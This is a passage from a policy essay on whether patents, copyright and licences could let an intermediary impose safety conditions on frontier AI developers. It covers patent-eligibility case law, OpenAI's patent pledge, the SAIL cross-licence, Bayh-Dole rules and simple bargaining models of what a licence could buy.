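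American copyright protects works by human authors. A computer produces a model's weights by adjusting billions of numbers automatically, so it is hard to identify a human author. Henderson and Lemley argue that even if a court found one, copyright probably would not protect the weights, because they are functional. The text and pictures a model generates may also lack a human author, and most AI companies disclaim ownership of them anyway.

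They also consider two other routes based on copyright. The weights may contain encoded copies of works the model was trained on, but other people usually own the copyright in those works. The company owns the copyright in the ordinary program code needed to run the model, but a determined user could write a replacement.

Without copyright, a licensor can sue only for breach of contract, even if the terms are drafted as conditions, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. This makes the dropped clauses identified by Jewitt and colleagues a more serious problem, because a programmer who gets a model inside a permissively licensed application may never have seen or accepted the original terms.

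ccBitTorrent's *ccBT RAIL* licence grants copyright and patent permissions on condition that users follow its rules. A further section governs use of the model if a court finds that those grants do not hold. The licensor can then still bring a contract claim against people who accepted the licence, but not against those who did not.

A later ruling supports the first step of the argument. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. The case concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, so the court did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough. An AI company could still argue that its engineers make creative choices when they select the data and design the training. It would then have to answer the objection that weights are functional.

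Patents avoid this problem because they protect functional things. An intermediary that wanted to set conditions on AI developers would therefore do better with a patent on a training method or a chip than with copyright in a model. However, the AI companies have begun to make promises about their patents as well, and these contain no safety conditions.

### OpenAI's patent pledge

In 2024 OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge does not cover anyone who threatens or sues the company, or who helps others to do so. It also excludes those who "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

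That last exception might have some use for safety, since OpenAI could in theory enforce a patent against a company whose reckless product hurt people who also used ChatGPT. But the pledge does not define harm, so a company that wanted to stay within it could not know what to do. The law firm MBHB complains in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that the exception could cover a competitor, or even a critic.

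MBHB also argues that the pledge is not binding, because a statement on a website is not a contract. OpenAI could withdraw it at any time, and it would probably not bind anyone who bought the patents. This argument may go slightly too far, since courts sometimes block a suit if the patent owner led the defendant to believe it would not be sued. The pledge had little practical effect when OpenAI made it, because OpenAI held few patents and relied mainly on trade secrets. MBHB found only 11 granted US patents in OpenAI's name, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone.

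### Free cross-licensing through SAIL

In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation, or SAIL. Its members license to one another their patents on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used to build other products. The foundation says it aims to speed up AI development and reduce spending on legal disputes, particularly with firms that buy patents to enforce them (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026). Block and Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank joined as board observers.

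Each participant in the patent commons gets a worldwide licence that it cannot transfer or pass on to others, according to *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Participants pay no royalties, only a fee of $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. The licence covers foundation models and their supporting software, including training software, but excludes hardware, user applications and versions of a model built for a particular field, according to Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026).

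None of these three accounts mentions a safety condition. The closest thing to a test of good conduct concerns intellectual property. SAIL's manager, Linda Biel, told Scherer that the foundation had not ruled out letting Chinese companies join but was wary of companies with "a history of not respecting IP rights".

SAIL makes gatekeeping harder because its members no longer need one another's permission to use the patents it covers. Anthropic, for example, can no longer use one of those patents to demand safety tests from Meta. Anthropic gave up little, since it owns only about 0.3 percent of the patents that, according to Scherer, would probably qualify. IBM owns about 60 percent and Microsoft about 32 percent.

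An intermediary could not easily get round this by buying patents from a member. Under a long-standing rule of patent law, a buyer takes a patent subject to the licences already granted on it, so the other members could keep using the invention. The intermediary could still set conditions for companies outside SAIL (in April these included OpenAI, Google and xAI), but then some leading developers would have safety duties while their competitors used the same invention without any.

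Joining SAIL would be worse for the intermediary, whose plan depends on being able to refuse licences. It would have to license its own foundation-model patents to every member on the standard terms.

SAIL could in principle add a safety condition. Its model is the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to use their patents against the Linux operating system and related open-source software. The Open Invention Network's *Corporate Overview* lists more than 4,100 participating organisations, so a patent group can get many companies to accept a rule about their conduct. They accept it because each benefits when the others don't sue. A safety condition would require time and money from each member, and the main reward would be protection from patent suits by IBM, Microsoft and the other members. OpenAI and Google did not have that protection in April. The founding companies also make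 up SAIL's board, so they would have to vote to bind themselves.

SAIL's licence covers only what its members own, so it does not cover outsiders' patents. In November 2026 a little-known Texas company sued OpenAI and Anthropic over five patents that it says cover basic features of their models, including attention mechanisms and reasoning. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which reports the lawsuit, is a blog post containing an analysis by ChatGPT, so the details may be unreliable. Anthropic's membership of SAIL would not give it a licence to those patents. It also would not give Anthropic a licence to the fast chip link that the forum proposal's intermediary might own, because that link is hardware.

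## Can anyone own the research that AI developers depend on?

An intermediary could own a method, such as a cheaper way to train a model, instead of hardware. Every leading developer relies on the same few methods, and university researchers keep publishing new ones. But methods are harder to patent than chips, and unlicensed use is much harder to detect.

### Google's patents on the transformer

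The transformer is the closest thing AI has to a method that everyone needs. Almost every leading language model uses this design for a neural network, which is a program that learns from examples. Its main operation, attention, calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. Uszkoreit (2017) introduced the design in *Transformer*, on Google's research blog, and reported that it translated better than older kinds of network.

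Google both published and patented the idea. The Canadian patent record (Google, 2018) shows that Google filed its first US application on 23 May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers posted their paper. The first US patent followed in October 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's page on one of the inventors, *Ashish Teku Vaswani*. Google obtained a second in July 2020, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), and filed another application under the same title in January 2024 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024). The patents could last until about 2038.

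OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all built models on the transformer, and Google is not known to have sued anyone over these patents. This may be because the patents don't cover what its rivals built. A product infringes a patent only if it has every element of at least one of the patent's numbered claims. The original transformer had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. A commenter on the forum thread *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* understands the patent to cover only designs with both parts, and OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder. But this is one person's reading, and Google may have worded its later claims more broadly.

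Google also says it uses patents defensively. According to its *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation*, it was among the first companies to promise not to sue users or developers of open-source software over specified patents unless they attacked first. Google's *Patent Programs* calls this promise the Open Patent Non-Assert Pledge. It would not protect a closed model like GPT or Claude. But if Google sued Microsoft or Meta, it could expect them to sue back over their own patents.

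Nobody knows whether Google could have used the patents to hold its rivals to conditions, because it never tried. It would also have had to wait, because an owner cannot sue until the patent office grants the patent. In this case that took almost two and a half years from the first application, and by then OpenAI had announced two GPT models.

### Is a training method an invention or just an idea?

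Under American law, an inventor can patent a new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or material. Courts make an exception for laws of nature, which cast doubt on Duke's Alzheimer's patents, and another for abstract ideas. They worry that a patent on either would let one owner stop others from using tools that everybody needs. Patents on training methods are at risk under the abstract ideas exception because the methods consist largely of mathematics.

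Judges decide whether an invention is eligible for a patent using a two-step test from the Supreme Court's *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). As Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) explains, a judge first asks whether a claim is directed to something ineligible, such as an abstract idea. If so, the judge asks whether the claim adds an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application. The company Alice had patented the use of a computer as a middleman in financial trades, to protect each side if the other failed to pay. The Court held that using a middleman was an old and abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

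In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided how the test applies to machine learning. Recentive Analytics had sued Fox over patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes a broadcaster shows in each area. At step one the court found that the patents applied a generic technique in a new setting, and Recentive conceded that it had not claimed a specific way of improving the algorithm. At step two Recentive argued that its software was inventive because it kept updating the schedules as new data came in, but the court found that this only restated the abstract idea.

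The court rejected only patents that apply generic machine learning to new data "without disclosing improvements to the machine learning models", according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025.

A patent application from Google's AI company, DeepMind, is an example of such an improvement. A neural network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Guillaume Desjardins and other DeepMind researchers found a training method that prevents this. It estimates how much each of the model's weights matters to the first task and protects the important ones while the model learns the second. The method also needs less storage and a less complex system, according to *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*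 (Kim, 2025), a memo to the patent office's examiners.

According to Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026), the patent office's appeal board rejected the application's method in March 2025 as an unpatentable "mathematical algorithm", and in July it refused to reconsider, citing *Recentive*. In September a review panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, overturned the board. The panel agreed that the claims contained an abstract mathematical calculation, but found that as a whole they improved how the model itself operates. In November the office made the panel's decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, binding on its staff.

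DeepMind still did not win its patent, because the examiner had also rejected the method as obvious in light of earlier work, and that rejection stood (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). A university's method would face the same test. Academic researchers publish so much about AI that an examiner has plenty of earlier work to cite, and an inventor's own paper can count against a late application. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply, but many other countries give them no general grace period, so an intermediary would want to hear about a discovery before the researchers posted it online.

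### A patent that a court may cancel

The US patent office is now more willing to grant patents on AI inventions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that claims that explain how a model is trained, or how its design improves performance, are more likely to be approved. The office also encourages applicants to file separate declarations with evidence that their invention is a technological advance. It says applicants who do so are having success, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bulletin New USPTO Guidance And AI Risks* (2026).

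Courts do not have to accept the office's reading of the law, so the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) expects that some patents will become easier to get but remain hard to enforce. Squires opposes excluding AI inventions because he believes that doing so "jeopardizes America's leadership" in the technology. The Federal Circuit has to follow *Alice* whether or not it agrees with him, and it hears from a defendant who has a strong incentive to challenge the patent.

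The *Recentive* and *Desjardins* decisions can be reconciled because Recentive used a known technique on new data, whereas DeepMind changed the technique. But it is often hard to say whether an invention improves machine learning or merely uses it. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), observes that both decisions mix the question of whether an invention is eligible for a patent with the separate question of whether it is obvious.

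The most relevant case since then involved a university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which owned a patent on a way for computers to understand requests in ordinary language by drawing on past cases. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026) recounts that the university and its exclusive licensee, CF Dynamic Advances, sued Amazon in 2018 over the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant. The trial judge threw out the suit in 2024, and the Federal Circuit upheld that decision in February 2026.

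Rensselaer argued that nobody had used this kind of reasoning for language before. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Ineligibility of AI Patent* (2026), the court answered that this made the method new but did not supply an inventive concept. The same judge wrote both this opinion and *Recentive*, as Crouch notes in *The Recentive Ratchet* (2026).

CF Dynamic Advances was in much the same position as the proposed intermediary, and it lost its case after almost eight years, although Apple had agreed in 2016 to pay $24.9 million to settle a suit over the same patent and its assistant, Siri. A company may pay to end a dispute over a doubtful patent, but a safety licensor needs the company to keep following the licence's terms, and the company can go back to court if those terms become a burden.

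The Federal Circuit remained strict about patent eligibility through 2026. In July it ruled against Dental Monitoring, which had patented the use of a "deep learning device" to check how well a patient's teeth aligners fit. The company had trained the device on more than a thousand dental images. Morgan Lewis explains that the court regarded such training as a normal part of machine learning, and that the patents described the device as a choice from well-known networks. In September the court reversed a trial judge who had upheld patent claims on calculating profitability (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). In November the Supreme Court declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

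Congress could change the law by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the exceptions that judges have created with five statutory exclusions, including one for a mathematical formula on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the bill in July 2026, but its chairman said the members had reached no consensus, according to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026). A witness from a technology trade group defended the present law as predictable, citing a study which found that the Federal Circuit upheld 85.3 percent of trial courts' eligibility decisions between 2012 and 2023.

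None of the 2026 rulings concerned a method like DeepMind's. A university that found a cheaper way to train any large model would have a better argument than Recentive or Rensselaer did, because it would have improved machine learning itself. The patent should describe exactly how the improvement works. Even so, the intermediary might not know for years whether a court would uphold the patent, and a developer that disliked the safety conditions could use the method anyway and wait to be sued.

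### Training behind closed doors

To sue, the intermediary would first have to find out that the developer was using the method. A patent lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg raised this problem in response to *Desjardins*, asking how anyone would detect infringement that "happens behind closed doors". A customer who uses a model over the internet sees its answers, but these rarely reveal how the company trained it, because two training methods can produce models that behave almost identically.

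Some evidence of which methods developers use is public. Their staff publish papers, give talks and apply for patents, and a model's name can identify a method, as in GPT, where the T stands for transformer. If a company releases a model for download, outsiders can inspect its design, although the files may not show how the company trained it. Former employees know more, but they have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

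A lawsuit would give the patent owner much better access, because in the American procedure called discovery it could demand source code and training records and question engineers under oath. But a court can dismiss the suit before that stage unless the complaint contains enough facts to make infringement plausible. This favours patents on things that outsiders can observe. In September 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over patents that cover retrieval, personalisation and content generation (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). Users can see all of these at work in a product. The owner of a patent on a method for cutting the cost of a training run would have far fewer facts to put in a complaint.

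A developer could also train abroad. American law lets the owner of a patented process sue over goods made with it overseas and then imported, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers only physical goods, not information. A model's weights are information, so a developer could probably use the patented method in another country and import the finished model. The intermediary would therefore need patents wherever developers might train.

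University patents would give the intermediary one advantage, because a developer could not easily escape them by showing that it had used the invention first. In the United States, a company that has used a process commercially for long enough before someone else patents it generally has a defence against infringement. AI developers keep so many of their methods secret that they might often try to rely on this defence. But Congress largely withheld it where a university owned the invention from the start.

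### Chips that a patent owner can take apart

Hardware is easier to examine. Specialist firms remove a chip's layers and photograph its circuits. Hardware patents are also less likely to fail as abstract ideas, although some do. Andrei Iancu, a former head of the patent office, complained at the Senate hearing that courts had treated a digital camera with several lenses as an abstract idea.

Hardware patents can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2009 Carnegie Mellon University sued the chip maker Marvell over patents on reading data accurately from hard disks. During the lawsuit, it learned that Marvell's engineers had named internal software after one of the university's inventors. A jury awarded the university about $1.17 billion in 2012. The Federal Circuit upheld the finding of infringement in 2015 but ordered a new trial on damages for chips that never entered the United States,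 because the university had to show that Marvell had sold them there. Marvell settled in 2016 for $750 million.

A sum this large gets a company's attention, but the university obtained only money, several years after the infringement began. Marvell also sold its chips to other companies, whereas the largest AI developers increasingly design chips for their own data centres, so an outsider can't easily get hold of one.

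Singular Computing, founded by the computer scientist Joseph Bates, sued Google in late 2019, alleging that Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), used Bates's designs (ITPro, *Google looks to "set the record straight"*). Singular asked for up to $7 billion. Google told Verdict that it had developed the chips independently, but independent development is not in itself a defence to patent infringement. The two sides settled in January 2024, just before closing arguments, and did not disclose the terms. Bates says he had shown Google his work, so he had a reason to suspect infringement that the owner of a university patent may not have.

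### Two companies that move data with light

Several companies are working on technology much like the chip link in the forum proposal. They are trying to connect AI chips with light, because electrical signals lose strength and waste energy as they travel along copper wires. Two of the best known, Ayar Labs and Lightmatter, grew out of university research.

Ayar Labs began in 2015 with researchers from MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Colorado Boulder. That year their team published a paper in *Nature* describing a processor that communicated directly using light. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, helped pay for the work. An intermediary that wanted to control the whole invention would probably have had to deal with the technology transfer offices of all three universities.

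Nicholas Harris and Darius Bunandar, who had worked on optical chips at MIT, founded Lightmatter with Thomas Graham in 2017. They first wanted to use light for the calculations in AI models, but later focused more on Passage, which uses light to connect chips. As a start-up develops its technology, it files its own patents, and these can come to matter more than the ones it began with. An intermediary that held only the original university patents might find that the product no longer depended on them.

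Ayar Labs raised $155 million in December 2024 from investors that included AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, all of which make AI chips. Lightmatter had raised $400 million two months earlier, at a valuation of $4.4 billion, and its investors included GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. Both start-ups were private, so, unlike Editas, they did not have to publish their university licences. Universities generally keep ownership of the patents they license to start-ups and take fees, royalties or a small shareholding in return.

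A safety intermediary would struggle to compete for inventions like these. The inventors often want to start a company themselves, and the university has good reason to let them, because the inventors know how to make the technology work. The company's investors would dislike safety conditions that put off customers, especially if those investors are themselves customers or suppliers of AI developers.

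A more realistic approach might be to leave the patents with the start-up and persuade the university to write safety conditions into its licence, as the Broad Institute did with its restrictions on Editas. The university has the most influence before the start-up raises money, because investors will want to see that the start-up has the rights it needs. The start-up would then have to pass the conditions on to AI developers before selling them anything. But if a university insisted on this, its researchers might take their next idea elsewhere.

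### What the government keeps

Federal funding for an invention comes with obligations that stay with the patent. Under the Bayh–Dole Act, the government gets a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. A developer that refused the intermediary's conditions might therefore still be able to use a federally funded chip link for government work.

The Act also affects how the intermediary could acquire the patent. A university normally needs the funding agency's approval to transfer ownership, unless the recipient is an organisation that manages inventions as one of its primary functions. The intermediary's founders could set it up to qualify. If it took an exclusive licence instead, as the forum proposal would probably require, it would have to agree that products using the invention would be made substantially in the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's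 advanced chips, so the intermediary might need the agency to waive this rule.

The government's strongest power is called march-in. The funding agency can require the patent owner or its exclusive licensee to license the invention to another company on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. The Act allows this on four grounds:

- The owner or licensee is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
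- There is a health or safety need that they are not reasonably meeting.
- They are not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken the rule about manufacturing in the United States, or the owner never obtained the required promise to follow it.

Despite the mention of safety, an agency could not use march-in to take a technology away from a reckless developer, because march-in can only give more companies access to an invention. But a developer could ask the agency to use march-in against the intermediary. The Act's definition of practical use includes making the benefits available to the public on reasonable terms, and the developer would argue that the safety conditions were unreasonable.

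By the middle of 2025 no agency had ever marched in, although campaigners had repeatedly asked the National Institutes of Health to do so over drug prices. The process is also slow, because an order based on failure to use the invention cannot take effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals. But in August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to use the power against Harvard, during a wider conflict between the university and the Trump administration. An intermediary that angered the government could face a similar threat. It could resist much more easily if at least one developer had already accepted its conditions and was using the invention.

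## How much safety could a licence buy?

Even with a patent that a court would uphold, the intermediary has limited bargaining power, because a developer can refuse the licence and use something else. The developer will accept if

V − p − C ≥ 0

where V is the technology's value over the developer's next best alternative, p is the royalty and C is the cost of meeting the safety conditions. C can therefore never exceed V − p, and every dollar of royalty leaves a dollar less for safety, the same trade-off behind the discounts that Guerrini and colleagues describe in biotechnology. A donor could push p below zero by paying developers to sign, but it could do that without owning a patent.

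### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $15 billion a year on compute and takes in $17 billion a quarter. The intermediary's chip link would cut its compute bill by 8 percent, and the best substitute would cut it by 5 percent. All of these figures are assumptions. The link would save $1.2 billion a year and the substitute would save $750 million, so a one-year licence has a V of $450 million.

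If the only safety condition is an outside audit costing $20 million a year, the developer will accept, and could pay a royalty of up to $430 million as well. If the licence makes it hold back a new model for extra testing, and the delay costs 5 percent of one quarter's revenue (less than five days' sales), the developer would lose $850 million, so it will refuse even a free licence.

The refusal is less certain than the acceptance, because the $850 million is lost revenue and the lost profit would be smaller. If serving its customers would have cost the developer half of that sum, the delay would cost it $425 million, and it might just accept a free licence. V could also be higher than $450 million if chips were too scarce for the developer to buy more at the usual price. An audit that reassured business customers would also recover part of its own cost.

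In practice the intermediary would not get all of V. In *Patent Licensing Revisited*, Hernández-Murillo and Llobet (2004) give the patent owner all the bargaining power because its licensees are many and tiny, but leading AI developers are few and very large, so they could bargain for a share. An even split would leave the intermediary $225 million to divide between royalties and safety.

The developer would also know much better than the intermediary how good the substitute was, and would have an incentive to overstate its quality. Hernández-Murillo and Llobet find that an owner who cannot tell how much each firm values an invention does best by offering a menu of contracts. An intermediary could likewise offer strict conditions with a low royalty, or lighter conditions with a high one. But the developers that found the strict conditions most burdensome would then pay the higher royalty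 to avoid them, and those developers may be the ones that most need them.

### When rivals have already signed

If several rivals already use the link, the developer may be willing to give up less for it. Hernández-Murillo and Llobet explain that in the usual models each new licence lowers another firm's costs, so competition pushes prices down and every firm's profits fall. Licensees lose more than firms without a licence, which makes a licence less attractive. If competition shrank our developer's business so that it needed only $10 billion of compute, V would drop to $300 million.

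The market looks competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, reports usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19 percent of usage, and no other reached 16 percent. These figures cover only one platform at one point in time, though, and most large customers may buy elsewhere.

Fear of a rival can also help the intermediary, because a developer that refuses the licence may lose customers to competitors that accepted it. Refusing can then leave it worse off than if nobody had the link. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses sales of this kind, using the example of Ukraine, which inherited a nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles, but both paid Ukraine to give them up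 because they feared who else might get them. Our developer would accept the $850 million delay if refusing would cost it a further $400 million in business lost to rivals with the link. Such a loss is most likely where a small lead wins a large share of customers.

Rivals' licences also affect C. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. If those competitors had accepted the same delay, customers would have fewer alternatives. Suppose three-quarters of the $850 million was business lost to faster rivals. A delay that bound everyone would then cost the developer about $210 million, which is less than V even after competition has cut V to $300 million. The intermediary could therefore write a delay clause that took effect only when all the leading developers had signed. A single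 large developer could stop the clause from taking effect by making do with the substitute instead of signing.

Economic models of the AI race suggest that safety conditions work much better when they bind every developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a common rule on how much compute goes into research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a published scenario, so the size of the effect is illustrative.

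In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, these commitments don't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. Even if every developer had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only to 53.6 percent. The audit that our developer would happily accept might therefore do little to reduce the danger from racing.

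A licence that required developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do might do more for safety, while burdening them much less than a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough they can hold each other back without any outside rule, because each knows that the other will respond if it pulls ahead. This is harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities, since a firm can then build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Mandatory disclosure might therefore help developers restrain one another.

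### How long the advantage would last

The example so far covers one year. Over a five-year licence, V would add up to $2.25 billion, ignoring interest, and the developer would accept a single $850 million delay. But if it expected a design-around to be ready in a year, it would count only the first year's $450 million and refuse the delay. It would still accept the annual audit, but only until it no longer needed the link.

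AI could shorten that year. The best evidence comes from software. Blanchard, who maintains Chardet, a widely used program that detects a text file's encoding, wanted to replace its copyleft licence. He says, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that he started the rewrite in an empty folder and told Anthropic's Claude not to base anything on the old code. The plan for the rewrite is dated 25 February 2026. By early March the new version was out under a permissive licence and people were arguing about whether this was legal, as Meeker recounts in *The Chardet Controversy*.

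According to LWN, the original author objected that the rewrite wasn't independent because the people behind it knew the old code too well. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote a version of the old code's licence, commented that he saw no basis for requiring the new program to keep that licence (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

AI would have to find a different method to avoid a patent, because rewriting the code would not be enough. For a chip link, a manufacturer would still have to make and test the hardware. Suppose design takes six months of the year and AI cuts that to one month. The design-around would then be ready after seven months, and the licence would be worth about $260 million to the developer in total.

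A developer without the licence could also make up the lost ground in other ways. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get more out of its compute, with frequent gains of about 1.2 times and rare ones of about 10 times. He guessed that together these amounted to about a fourfold gain each year. At that rate, the link's advantage over its substitute equals about eight days of ordinary progress. A licence condition that slowed development by more than eight days would leave the developer further behind than if it had refused the licence.

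The intermediary would have more bargaining power once a developer had built data centres around the link, because switching would then mean replacing equipment. Economists call the use of such power "hold-up", and Layne-Farrar and Schmidt's *Licensing Complementary Patents* treats it as the main source of excessive royalties. A well-advised developer would foresee this and insist on fixed terms before building. The intermediary should therefore settle the safety conditions at the start and make them last as long as the developer uses the hardware.

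### Would the time saved go to safety?

The forum proposal would also have developers put some of the time they save into safety work. Suppose a breakthrough bigger than the chip link cuts a 100-day training run to 80 days. A developer that spent half of the saved time on safety would finish in 90 days, with ten more days of safety work and a model that still arrives ten days sooner. It would keep to its old pace only if it spent all 20 days on safety.

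Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the developer does in those ten days. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally gives 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable and 5 percent to safety. Half of what it learns about safety comes with time alone, and extra compute brings diminishing returns. On these assumptions, a developer that moved all its capability compute to safety research for the ten days would learn about safety roughly twice as fast as usual. After 90 days it would know about as much as it would have known after 100 days without the condition. If it set aside the ten days but added no compute, it would know a tenth less. In either case, outside researchers and regulators would have ten fewer days to prepare. A useful condition would therefore have to specify an amount of compute as well as a number of days.

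However, there may be no saved days to share, because the developer could keep its 100-day run and do 25 percent more computation in it. Amodei expects companies to do this, because a smarter model is worth so much that they put all their efficiency gains into training one, and often increase their spending as well. Past trends fit this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training an image classifier to a given accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Yet the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months since 2010.

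The intermediary could ask for a share of the money saved, which would avoid arguments about how long a run would otherwise have taken. Half of V in the chip example is $225 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the developer's compute budget. That would pay for a lot of safety research, but the developer would still have the other half to spend on a more capable model.

### Would the scheme speed up the danger?

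The main objection to the forum proposal is that it would accelerate the technology it is meant to make safe. An intermediary that helped bring a faster chip link to market would help developers build more powerful models sooner, and the safety work it got in return might not make up for this.

The objection has support from differential technology development, the view that society should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early example in the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities how to defend themselves. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it, where people can foresee the effects and influence the timing. A general-purpose chip link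 is a poor candidate for advancing because it would make work on capabilities cheaper as well as safety research, and developers use far more of their compute for capabilities.

Cheaper compute does not always make a race more dangerous. In a well-known model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on, each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, and this pushes its rivals to do the same. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the price of compute to a race of this kind. Their developers divide compute between performance and safety:

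performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are equal, cheaper compute raises the danger when a 1 percent gain in performance undoes more than 1 percent of safety. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced models, so this result does not settle whether a cheaper link would be harmful on its own.

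A conditional licence differs from a general fall in prices because only developers that accept the conditions benefit. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a more careful developer often improves safety when it takes safety much more seriously than its rivals. But helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful can backfire, because its rivals cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically on many cases but did not prove them in general. Their model does not include safety commitments, and they suggest studying compute discounts in return for such commitments as a next step.

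Supporters of the scheme can reply that developers would get the invention anyway, and without any conditions. This reply is strong if it is true. Let q be the chance that someone else would have brought the invention to the same developers at about the same time. Let A now stand for the risk added by having the invention, and S for the risk removed by the safety conditions. The scheme reduces risk overall only if

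S > (1 − q) × A

If q is 1, any condition that improves a developer's behaviour is a gain. If q is 0.8, the conditions have to offset only a fifth of the added risk. If q is 0, they have to offset all of it. In that case, the intermediary would do better to leave the invention in the laboratory unless it was confident that the conditions could offset the whole risk.

The reply also holds only if S is more than zero, so the conditions must make developers do something they would not have done anyway. An audit that a developer had already planned would not count.

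Unfortunately, q is likely to be lowest for the inventions that the intermediary could most easily get. Ayar Labs and Lightmatter raised hundreds of millions of dollars for their optical links, so those links would almost certainly exist without a safety intermediary. But anyone who wanted to control the rights would have had to outbid wealthy investors and then charge high royalties to recover the cost, leaving little of V for safety. The cheap inventions are mostly those that no company has wanted. If the intermediary spent its money and effort turning one of these into a product, it would be responsible for most of the acceleration.

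The objection is weakest when a university is about to license an invention to a start-up and agrees to add safety conditions. The start-up would have developed the invention anyway, so q is close to 1. Nobody has to buy the rights, and the conditions only have to be light enough that the start-up's customers still prefer its product to the next best one.

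## What could the licence require, and how would anyone know it was obeyed?

Even a light safety condition is useless unless a judge or arbitrator can tell whether the developer has broken it. The forum proposal's first term, that licensees must prioritise safety, would fail this test. It doesn't specify what safety must take priority over, who in the company must prioritise it, or what the developer would do differently day to day.

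A developer could sincerely defend almost any decision under such a term. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei describing Anthropic's strategy as showing by example that responsible practices are possible. Few companies would copy a developer that had fallen far behind, so a developer with this strategy could argue that releasing its next model quickly was the safest choice.

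Courts do sometimes enforce vague promises. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer had promised its "best efforts" to keep up sales of Ballantine beer. It slashed the advertising and closed most of the distribution centres, and an American appeals court held that it had broken the promise. The judges could count the barrels sold and use the royalty on each one to work out what the breach had cost, but there is no similar way to measure safety.

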